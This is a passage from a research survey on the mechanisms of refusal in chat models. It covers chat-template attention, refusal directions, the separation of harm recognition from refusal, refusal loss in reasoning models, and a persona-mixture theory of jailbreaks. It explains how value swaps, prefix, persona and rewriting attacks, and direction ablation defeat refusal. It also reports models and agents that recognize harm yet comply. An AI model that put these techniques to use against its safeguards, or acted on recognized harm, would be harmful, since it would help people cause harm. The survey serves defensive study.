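where v(i), the value state, is the information the head takes from position i.

Leong and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in tokens. For each head, they added up the weight that the last template token placed on a region R, which was either the request or the template tokens after it. They then compared the averages:

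shift(R) = weight on R for harmful requests − weight on R for harmless requests

The study covered six chat models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 2, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. In all of them, the largest shifts in attention between harmless and harmful requests tended to be away from the request and towards the template. For example, one attention head in Llama 3 8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless question about green tea, but on the template word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

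Attention weights add up to one, so more attention to the template usually means less to the request. These two shifts are therefore largely a single finding. The weights also don't show whether the information affects the response.

### Swapping the information

To test that, Leong and colleagues ran each model on a harmless request, saved its value states and inserted them while the model processed a harmful request. They measured the result with a compliance score, which reflects how closely the model's final activations resemble those for harmless requests. The underlying probe separated the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy. The effect of a swap is essentially the share of the gap that it closes:

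[score(harmful, swapped) − score(harmful)] / [score(harmless) − score(harmful)]

Swapping the template's value states in a few important heads raised the score substantially, while swapping the request's did little. In most models, a large difference between the two remained even when the swap covered many more heads.

The swap changed only what the last token received, after the other template tokens had already absorbed information from the harmful request. The experiment therefore shows where the last token gets its information but not where that information originated, so the models may still be using the request.

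A second experiment measured actual responses. Leong and colleagues kept the harmless value states at the template tokens throughout each response and left the value states of the harmful request unchanged. The models then complied about as often as they did under three established attacks, or more often. The difference was clearest for the two Llama 3 models, which mostly resisted the attacks. In the published examples, the responses stayed on the harmful topic, so the swap had removed the refusal but not the model's information about the request.

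This is strong evidence that the template tokens influence refusal. But the swap both removes a warning and inserts traces of a harmless request, which may themselves push the model towards answering. Users also can't make this swap by typing into a chat window, so the experiment can't establish that ordinary attacks work the same way.

### From the request to the first word

The proposed mechanism has three steps, and each can fail.

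The model first has to detect that the request is harmful. If it doesn't, perhaps because the request is in an unfamiliar format, it has no signal of harmfulness to pass on to later processing.

Attention heads then carry the information to the template tokens. Leong and colleagues traced this in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B by copying activations from harmful requests into harmless ones. The activations that contributed most to refusal were mainly in the middle layers, at template tokens before the last one.

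They also probed Llama 3 8B for harmfulness at each template token under two kinds of attack, one that adds optimized text to a request and one that has another model rewrite the request. When an attack failed, the harmfulness reading at the last few template tokens started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of a plain harmful request. When an attack succeeded, the reading rose only modestly. Successful attacks therefore seem to take effect before the response begins. But the reading was low at every template token, so the attacks may have either blocked the transfer of information or prevented the model from registering the harm at all.

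The activations at the last template token determine the probabilities for the first token of the response. Because alignment is shallow, the model may not refuse at this point even if its internal warning about the request is intact. It can still attend to the template when generating later tokens, but it rarely switches to a refusal once the response has a harmful opening.

Leong and colleagues tried to detach the safety check from this one location. They applied a harmfulness probe from the template to each token of the response, and added the harmfulness direction to the activations whenever the probe's output passed a threshold. The success rate of rewritten requests fell from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama 3 8B. They present this as a proof of concept because the model's learned reliance on the template remains.

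### Reinserting the template during a response

If refusal is tied to the template, inserting the assistant's marker tokens partway through a response should bring it back. *Any-Depth Alignment* tests this with two methods. The first periodically copies the unfinished response, adds the markers to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original response. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets the original continue. The second method uses a linear probe to classify the activations at one of the markers as harmful or harmless, without generating any text after them.

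Without this help, a 25-token harmful opening cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in most of the models tested. The next table gives Gemma 2 9B's refusal rates after a 500-token harmful opening, each as a range over four sets of requests.

| Method | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% |
| Training on recoveries | 47.0–61.3% |
| Markers, then continued writing | 79.2–93.6% |
| Markers, then a probe | 99.7–100% |

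Recovery training helped less as the opening got longer, but the probe stayed close to 100% up to 2,500 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening. Adding an assistant turn, which inserts the markers without access to the model's internals, restored its refusal rate to at least 90% at every length tested.

The method also works when an attack leads the model to write the harmful opening itself. These are success rates averaged over four attacks that alter the request:

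| Model | No defence | Markers, then continued writing | Markers, then a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

Continued writing helps least in the models that were easiest to attack, presumably because the markers can restore only as much refusal as training tied to them. The probe works well on all five models, so even a model that goes on to answer can contain usable information about harm. This fits the idea that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps.

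Both versions rarely interrupt harmless work. On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, they wrongly stopped Gemma 2 9B at most 1.8% of the time. On harmless requests that contain alarming words, the rates were 6.2% for continued writing and 0.4% for the probe. Without either check, the model refused 14.0% of those requests, but comparing the rates is misleading because the lower figures appear to count only stops triggered by the checks. Users would still encounter the model's own refusals.

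A model can output some harmful text before a check catches it, and anyone running an open-weight model can turn the checks off. The probe can also become outdated. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, Gemma 2 9B still stopped over 99% of supplied 100-token openings, but one class of rewritten requests got past the probe up to 50% of the time.

### Does the model know all along?

*Any-Depth Alignment* interprets these results to mean that models keep an assessment of harm throughout a response and that the markers unlock it. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that a model can assess harm at any point in a response but rarely refuses during ordinary generation.

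In one example with Gemma 2, features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful response and became active only at the inserted markers. It seems more likely that the model computed the decision to refuse at the markers than that it had computed the decision earlier and not used it. However, this is only one prompt, and the tool that identified the features was built for the base model.

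A simpler explanation for continued writing is that adding the markers starts a new assistant turn, so the next token is again the first token of a response, where safety training has its strongest effect. This explanation doesn't require the model to have had a hidden objection while writing the harmful text.

Results from probes give more support to the idea that knowledge of harm persists through a response, but they are mixed. Probes on the inserted markers classified held-out text with over 99.5% accuracy and consistently beat probes on the last token of the response. But Leong and colleagues found that a probe from the template's middle layers remained fairly accurate on ordinary response tokens, at least for the first 50. Some information about harm therefore seems to exist without new markers, though it may be harder to detect later in a response.

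Part of the probe's accuracy may come from recognizing a writing style, because a single deliberately corrupted GPT model wrote all the harmful training text and the harmful openings in the tests. Style can't explain all of the accuracy, though, because the probe also detected harmful responses that the tested models wrote under attack, and because probes on the last response token could have used the same stylistic clues but did worse.

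### Models that reason before answering

Leong and colleagues studied models that begin their answer immediately. Reasoning models, which are now standard, first write a chain of thought and close it with separate marker tokens, so there are more points at which they can settle on a refusal or lose it.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to track models' tendency to refuse as they reasoned. In poorly aligned models, it rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the closing markers. A few attention heads contributed most to the drop, and disabling 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10%. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The probe was trained on final token positions, so its mid-reasoning readings are less certain, but the effect of disabling the heads doesn't depend on those readings.

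A model's chain of thought also affects whether it refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, sampling five chains of thought per prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less once the chain was fixed. In one model, two opening sentences for the chain with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the end of the prompt can't have settled the outcome in such cases.

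*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that activations at the first reasoning token already predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing would give 50%). This is compatible with Yamaguchi and colleagues' findings if the prompt largely settles most cases and the reasoning decides the rest. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately included borderline requests, for which the reasoning is most likely to matter. The original claim about the template therefore seems too strong for reasoning models, although a refusal can still be lost at the marker tokens.

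### A learned shortcut or a limit of the format?

Some dependence on the template is unavoidable, even in a perfectly safe model. Everything that affects the first word of the response, including the reply's language and tone, has to reach the last position before the response, which is part of the template.

But the architecture allows the last token to draw on the request directly instead of relying on its neighbours, and it allows later tokens to reassess the response. Leong and colleagues describe the reliance on the template as a shortcut. Safety training normally places the same markers after every request, so a model that relies on them does well in training but may do badly when an unusual request disrupts the information reaching those markers.

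This is plausible, but Leong and colleagues examined only finished chat models. A direct test would compare models before and after safety training, or train otherwise identical models with fixed and varied templates. Results from reasoning models provide some indirect support. Yin and colleagues found large differences between models with the same basic architecture, and reduced attack success on plain harmful requests to below 5% by fine-tuning on under 2% of the available safety examples. If the failures came from a fixed limit of the architecture, fine-tuning on so few examples wouldn't have reduced them this much.

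If the reliance on the chat template is learned, it could be a form of mismatched generalization, with the template as part of the input that safety training has to cover. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) provides the clearest support. Mainstream methods for repairing a model's safety under one template often failed to stop harmful responses under another, or stopped them only by making the model worse at its intended task. But *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training small models to imitate larger ones weakened their safety both with and without the chat template, so dependence on a familiar template can't explain all of the loss.

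Attacks through a chat product are harder to classify, because the template is the same as in training and only the request is unusual. If rival instructions and unfamiliar encodings both weaken the warning signal at the template tokens, then competing objectives and mismatched generalization both work through the template, and it isn't a third cause. Leong and colleagues didn't test encoded requests, so it's still unclear whether both failures work this way.

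## Recognizing harm and refusing as separate steps

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. Someone who sees only the response can't tell which failure occurred.

Suppose a model recognizes the harm in a share R of harmful requests, refuses a share E of those, and never refuses the rest. The share of harmful requests that succeed is then

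1 − R × E

If a model recognizes 95% of harmful requests and refuses 60% of those it recognizes, 43% of harmful requests succeed. Perfect recognition would cut that only to 40%, while refusing every recognized request would cut it to 5%. If the two rates were swapped, 43% would still succeed, but perfect recognition would cut that to 5% and refusing every recognized request only to 40%. Because the attack success rate doesn't show which step is failing, researchers have looked inside models for separate signals of harm and refusal.

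### The refusal direction

Much of this work builds on Arditi and colleagues (2024), who studied thirteen open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each an activation direction that largely controls whether the model refuses. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation.

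Removing the part of the activations that lies along this direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, but had little effect on most tests of general ability. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

The tests don't show what the direction represents. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so harm and refusal nearly always occur together in the data used to calculate the direction. It could therefore represent a judgement that the request is harmful, a tendency to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

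### One direction or several?

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent instead of averaging to find directions with two properties: adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing how it handles harmless ones. Removing the averaged direction also lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With the new directions, this loss was 40% smaller on average.

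They then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Such a region is a cone, made up of every combination

v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

where the b's are perpendicular directions. Every direction in the cone can switch refusal on or off. The weights can't be negative because reversing one of the components could work against the others.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test, in which intervening on one direction must leave the other undisturbed across layers. They found several refusal directions that pass this test and concluded that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

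*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) looked at 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related ones were the most similar to each other. But steering along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper suggests that all the kinds share a core of refusal features, and that additional features shape the style of each.

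One direction is often enough to control refusal, even though refusal involves more than that direction. Neither revision separates recognizing harm from refusing, because doing so would require different data.

### Early evidence from safety prompts

Developers often place a safety prompt before the user's request, telling the model to behave responsibly. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, asked why this helps. Models may be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones without the prompt, or they may already be able to tell, and the prompt makes them more likely to refuse.

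They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions and tested eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters on them. The two sets of questions shared verbs and had almost the same average length. The table shows results for five of the models, with and without Meta's safety prompt for Llama 2.

| Model | Harmful questions answered, no prompt | With prompt | Harmless questions refused, no prompt | With prompt |
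|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| Code Llama | 4% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |

Even without a safety prompt, the models' activations for harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups, including in models that answered most of the harmful questions. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in a similar direction, towards activations that more often led to a refusal, without noticeably widening the gap between them. This shared shift explains why the models also refused more harmless questions.

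Zheng and colleagues used this to tune safety prompts automatically, pushing harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, tuning the Llama 2 prompt cut compliance from 10.3% to 1.4%.

Matching the verbs and lengths rules out some simple explanations for the separation, but not a difference in topic. A question about capturing a person and one about capturing precious moments differ in topic as well as in harm, so a model could separate them by topic alone.

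### Two positions in the prompt

A better way to separate recognizing harm from refusing is to study the model's mistakes. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that models accepted and harmless requests that models refused. None of the requests included an attack. For each one, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template that follows it.

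They compared each error with the two groups that models handle correctly, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, to see which group it resembled.

| Model's error | Resembles, at the end of the request | Resembles, at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Refuses a harmless request | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

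The activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded, while those at the end of the template grouped by how it responded. Among the neighbouring positions the study checked, only the last token of the request had activations that grouped by harmfulness in every model.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* notes, against its own interpretation, that the activations at the end of the template might still represent harm, but wrongly. The model would then accept a harmful request because it had misjudged the request as harmless, and the activations at that position would reflect the misjudgement. Grouping the activations can't rule this out.

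### A test that separates harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues therefore turned to steering. They calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. But adding either direction to a harmless request made models refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions do different things.

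Their solution was to follow each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Recognizing harm now calls for an agreeable word, while a tendency to refuse favours a negative one. The typical results were:

| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
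| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

The last row matters most for the refusal direction. The unchanged "No" on a harmless request could mean that the steering had no effect, but on a harmful request the same steering turned "Certainly" into "No", the opposite of what a signal of harm should do. The direction seems to push the model towards negative words regardless of their meaning in context.

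This makes "refusal" too strong a name for the direction. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader noted that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer. According to the reply, the name is indeed mainly functional, and the direction works by eliciting refusal words. Without the forced choice, a steered model might decline in some cases and say something like "No" in others. Refusal execution may therefore be shallower than a decision to decline, which would be consistent with a model's safety depending on its first few words.

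The separation also varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and diverge most in the late layers.

### Attacks, needless refusals and a detector

Researchers can measure a model's harmfulness and refusal signals separately to test which step an attack disrupts. Zhao and colleagues examined attacks that use optimized strings of text, persuasion, or prompt templates. The refusal signal was weak overall, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some attacks. At least some attacks therefore seem to succeed by disrupting refusal without preventing the model from recognizing harm. Ball and colleagues investigated whether different attacks share a mechanism that suppresses the harmfulness signal instead.

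Models can also refuse requests that they internally represent as harmless. When a model refused a harmless request, its activations at the end of the request often still fell on the harmless side. Even fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests changed the harmfulness signal very little.

This suggested a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activations lie closer to the harmful or the harmless group. On persuasion attacks that had worked against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. That is impressive for a signal the model already contains, but the detector still missed a quarter of these attacks, either because the model didn't recognize the harm or because the detector didn't pick up that recognition.

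Harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. Different ways of recognizing harm may therefore trigger one general way of refusing. Zhao and colleagues suggest this could explain why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe requests in one area sometimes weakens its safety in others.

### Recognition comes first in training too

If recognition and refusal are separate, they may come from different stages of training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this on OLMo 3 7B, whose developer has published checkpoints from many points in training.

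By the end of pretraining, the model's representation of moral content had almost completely settled. Fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later training barely changed it. The refusal direction, however, was mostly new in the chat model. The closest equivalent in the base model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with it, about twice the level expected by chance, so the base model contained only a faint precursor. Removing the refusal direction from the chat model cut refusals in the test from 25% to zero and left its moral judgements almost unchanged.

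Reblitz-Richardson then copied increasingly large parts of the moral representation between the matched requests in 42 pairs. Copying more of it changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about the size achieved with a single harm direction. In this model, refusal therefore appears to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to be unaffected by much of the moral content that the model uses when asked for a judgement.

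This causal result comes from one small model and doesn't seem to hold for all models. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal did respond to broader moral content, and the result for Qwen 2.5 7B was inconclusive.

*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* found that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining could steer the finished chat model, but only modestly. Directions from any stage after pretraining steered it much more effectively. Pretraining may therefore supply most of the model's ability to recognize harm, while later training gives that ability more influence over the response.

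### What a probe can show about what a model knows

Many claims that a model "knows" a request is harmful are based on a probe with near-perfect accuracy. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this accuracy can be misleading. Its probes were more than 98% accurate when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests. Accuracy fell sharply on harmful requests from other datasets, of which the probes for Llama 3.1 70B caught only 0.4% to 16.7%.

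A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to any model's activations, scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets. So the probes may have learned little more than vocabulary and phrasing.

Wang and colleagues tested the probes by rewriting harmful requests to have harmless content but the same sentence structure. For one dataset, the probe's accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, which means that it misclassified about four in five harmless rewrites as harmful. Rephrasing the same harmless content raised accuracy to 96.0%. Probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

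These results are better evidence of a problem with the probes than of a problem with the models. A probe learns whatever most easily separates its training examples. If the harmful examples share a style, the probe can learn that style even when the activations also contain a more general representation of harm, so its failure doesn't show that the representation is missing.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that supply the start of the model's response. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, such an attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. On a scale from 0 to 1, a probe's average harm score was nearly the same for harmful requests the model answered (0.975) as for those it refused (0.966), and far higher than for harmless requests (0.055).

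The model seems to recognize the harm but fail to refuse, though the experiment's design guarantees part of this result. The supplied opening comes after the request, so it can't change the activations at the request's tokens. The probe's average score was also only 0.49 on unsafe requests phrased differently from its training examples. Training it on more varied examples made it more sensitive, but raised its false alarm rate from 12% to 64% on harmless requests that sound harmful.

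Under a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and it was more likely to refuse requests with a stronger harm signal. When a refused request was paired with an answered one, the refused request had the stronger signal in 63% to 72% of pairs, depending on the layer. This complicates the formula at the start of this section, which treats recognition as all or nothing. If a stronger signal makes refusal more likely, better recognition could also improve execution.

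A successful probe shows that some simple function of the activations separates the examples researchers gave it. They need controls for phrasing, topic and refusal itself to conclude that the function tracks harm, and steering, as in Zhao and colleagues' test, to conclude that the model uses the information. Even then, saying that the model "knows" a request is harmful may be an overstatement. A person who knows that something is dangerous can usually use that knowledge in many situations, but a signal at one token of a short prompt may not be available in a long task.

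### Judging correctly and acting anyway

Researchers can test whether a model recognizes a harm without using probes, by asking it directly. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured both how well open-weight models identify a harm and whether they help someone carry it out. Each case pairs one model with one scenario. The table gives the share of cases in which the model scored at least 4 out of 5 for identifying the harm and at least 3 out of 5 for giving harmful guidance.

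| Area | Identified the harm and helped anyway |
|---|---|
| Trafficking | 4% |
| Corruption | 13% |
| Environmental harm | 14% |
| Elections | 14% |
| Labour abuses | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 53% |
| Surveillance | 79% |

These models can evidently recognize the harm in surveillance when asked about harm, but that doesn't show they recognize it when asked for a technical design. The question about harm may prompt a judgement that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

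*SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which are models that carry out tasks by clicking and typing on websites. When shown a task's pages and asked for a judgement, models that reasoned first said to stop on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of similar harmless ones. Without reasoning, models were much worse at distinguishing the two, saying to stop on 62% to 73% of harmful tasks and 38% to 44% of harmless ones.

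The agents often confirmed the harmful action anyway. Asking them the question just before the final click reduced harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points with reasoning and 5.3 without.

How often agents said they should stop depended heavily on where the crucial fact was. When it was on the current page, they said so in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks, and harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. When they had read it in an email several screens earlier, they said so in only 2% to 14%. In some cases, then, a model that seems to know an action is harmful and take it anyway has failed to recognize the harm at the time. It can judge the action correctly when shown all the facts together, but doesn't combine them when it acts.

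### Does reasoning repair recognition or execution?

Yin and colleagues found that the refusal signal in some poorly aligned models drops sharply at the end of their reasoning, a pattern they call the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the signal was about as strong as in well-aligned models. The researchers trained their probe to separate refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it mixes harm with refusal, as the original refusal direction does. The high readings before the drop may therefore partly reflect harmful subject matter, which makes the cliff less clear evidence of a failure to carry out a refusal than it appears.

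Their repair gives some support to the idea that the models already had most of what they needed to refuse harmful requests. For each training example, they measured how far the refusal signal fell from its level during the reasoning to its level at the end, and then fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest falls. On plain harmful requests, attack success dropped from 32.0% to 5.0% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on the full set of about 40,000 examples did only slightly better, with rates of 2.5% and 1.0%. The main comparison didn't include fine-tuning on 700 random examples, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing those with the largest falls.

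More reasoning doesn't fix the problem by itself. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests, with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% at 14 billion, and from 30.9% to 41.5% at 32 billion. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research finding that reasoning models have enough safety knowledge but fail to activate it as they reason.

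A model's written reasoning sometimes shows which step went wrong. *HarmThoughts* (2026) distinguishes passages where a model acknowledges that it should refuse and then overrides that judgment from passages where it argues that the request is harmless, perhaps because it is fictional or educational. In the first case the model recognizes the harm but fails to refuse, while in the second it reasons its way out of recognizing the harm. Reblitz-Richardson found that changing the reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, could tip it towards refusing or complying, even though its refusals depend on a signal of harm.

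Training can improve how a model structures its reasoning. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) trains a model to work out what a request is asking, assess whether it is harmful, and then reason according to that assessment. Leaving out the assessment step made the model substantially less safe.

An explicit assessment might improve recognition, because the model has to work out whether there is any harm. Or it might improve execution, because a refusal is the natural continuation once the model has written that a request is harmful. *ShallowDefend*'s results favour an effect on execution, since overwriting a model's written decision changed how safe its reply was. In *SEAM*, reasoning greatly improved recognition but had much less effect on what agents did when someone questioned them before the final click.

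Which step fails probably varies with the request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared explicit harmful requests with the same requests split into fragments that models had to combine. Without any surrounding text, models responded safely to 100% of the explicit requests but to only 52% to 60% of the fragmented ones. The refusal step clearly works for these requests when the harm is explicit. The models that gave unsafe responses had presumably pieced together enough of the goal to act on it, but hadn't treated it as a harmful request. An assessment that began by stating the goal might well help here, but it would help less with a model that already writes "I should refuse" and then complies anyway.

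Researchers could determine whether safety training improves recognition or refusal by separately recording the model's written judgment of whether a request is harmful and its final response, before and after training. If training improves recognition, the model should label more harmful requests as harmful. If it improves refusal, the model should refuse a larger share of the requests it labels harmful.

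### A tempting match with the two-way account

These two steps might correspond to the two causes from 2023. In mismatched generalization, an unfamiliar format would prevent the model from recognizing the harm. In competing objectives, the model would recognize the harm, but another goal would prevent it from refusing.

Some evidence is consistent with the idea that models recognize harm and refuse in separate steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that an attack that assigns the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Disguising a request as computer code suppressed both, as one would expect if the model failed to recognize the harm and so nothing triggered a refusal.

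Requests in less common languages, a standard example of mismatched generalization, also fit this two-step account fairly well. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a refusal direction from one safety-aligned language also works in others. If the mechanism for refusing carries over between languages, the failure is more likely to be in recognizing harm, or in the link between recognition and refusal.

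Other results are harder to reconcile with the match. A third attack in Chua and colleagues' study, which reworded requests, suppressed the harmfulness signal. That would suggest mismatched generalization, but the text was still ordinary language. The model also complied even though the refusal signal was active. So an active refusal signal in the prompt isn't always enough to produce a refusal, and a simple two-step account can't explain why.

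Recognition can also fail at first and recover later. Once the models began writing harmful answers, both signals returned strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks, and more weakly for the code attack. A failure of recognition can thus become a failure of execution, in which the model registers the harm in its own output but keeps writing. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the two signals together, at the prompt and during the response. This cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but the training also included ordinary refusals, which may explain part of the reduction.

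A deeper problem with the match is that recognizing harm is itself a capability. If recognition comes largely from pretraining and refusal from later training, as in OLMo 3, then a model with a gap in its safety training may well still recognize harm but fail to refuse. Surveillance could be such a case, since models identify the harm but developers may have given them few examples of refusing these requests.

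Competing objectives can likewise interfere with recognition. A model that developers have rewarded for being helpful may favour readings of a request that allow it to help, such as treating it as fiction. All four combinations therefore seem possible:

| Cause in training | Recognition fails | Execution fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | Code hides the harm from the model | The model calls surveillance harmful but has rarely practised refusing it |
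| Competing objectives | The wish to help leads the model to treat a request as fiction | A persona instruction suppresses refusal of a request that the model registers as harmful |

The causes suggested for the surveillance and fiction examples are guesses, since neither *Unpredictable Safety* nor *HarmThoughts* varied the training. Researchers could test the surveillance explanation by adding refusals of surveillance requests to a model's safety training. If the gap affects only the refusal step, the model should refuse more of these requests but call surveillance harmful no more often than before.

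## Refusal as the behaviour of an assistant persona

Giving a model a character to play is one of the most effective ways to get past its refusals. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses more than twice as often as encoding attacks did. One explanation is that refusing is part of a character. Pretraining text includes the words of doctors, swindlers, teachers and fictional villains, and a model that predicts this text well can write like any of them. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, makes one character the default, an assistant persona that is helpful, polite and unwilling to assist with crimes. If so, refusal should weaken whenever the context moves the model away from that default.

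*A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines latent personas as collections of correlated propensities, meaning habits that tend to occur together in pretraining text. A persona therefore doesn't have to resemble a person. If refusal belongs to the assistant persona, it should appear and disappear with the assistant's other habits, such as describing itself as an AI.

### Characters as a mixture

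Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into mathematics. They pick a behaviour, such as politeness, and score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then split the probability that a model gives to any text s into two components:

P(s) = α × P₋(s) + (1 − α) × P₊(s)

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. After the model has read a prompt s, that weight becomes

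α × P₋(s) / [α × P₋(s) + (1 − α) × P₊(s)]

So a prompt shifts weight to whichever persona was more likely to produce it. By Bayes' rule, each independent piece of context multiplies the odds of one persona over another by how many times more likely the first was to produce it.

Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the assistant, and each piece of context favours another persona by 2 to 1. After seven pieces, the odds are 99 to 128, so the assistant's probability has fallen from 99% to about 44%. The table also shows the case where training made the other persona about a hundred times rarer.

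| Pieces of context | Assistant's probability, starting at 99 to 1 | Starting at 9,999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 86% | 99.8% |
| 7 | 44% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 14 | 0.6% | 38% |

The extra training only doubles the number of pieces needed to bring the assistant below 50%, from seven to fourteen. The pieces have to be independent, because seven sentences that repeat the same hint have little more effect than one.

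Wolf and colleagues' main theorem generalizes this, and it needs three assumptions. The weight α has to be above zero, so training has made the bad behaviour rare but not impossible. The bad component's average score has to stay at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And on text typical of the bad component, each new sentence has to favour that component by at least β on average, measured as a KL divergence. For any small ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than

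(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] sentences

Experiments on Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. The largest α in that range is only about one in 66 million. Yet with ε set to 0.1, the formula gives a length of two to seven sentences, because even at the lowest β, 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148.

Some common safeguards increase the required length but don't remove the problem. A safety prompt adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length. Generating n responses and keeping the best one adds only log(n)/β sentences. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so a user needs more text than in a single prompt.

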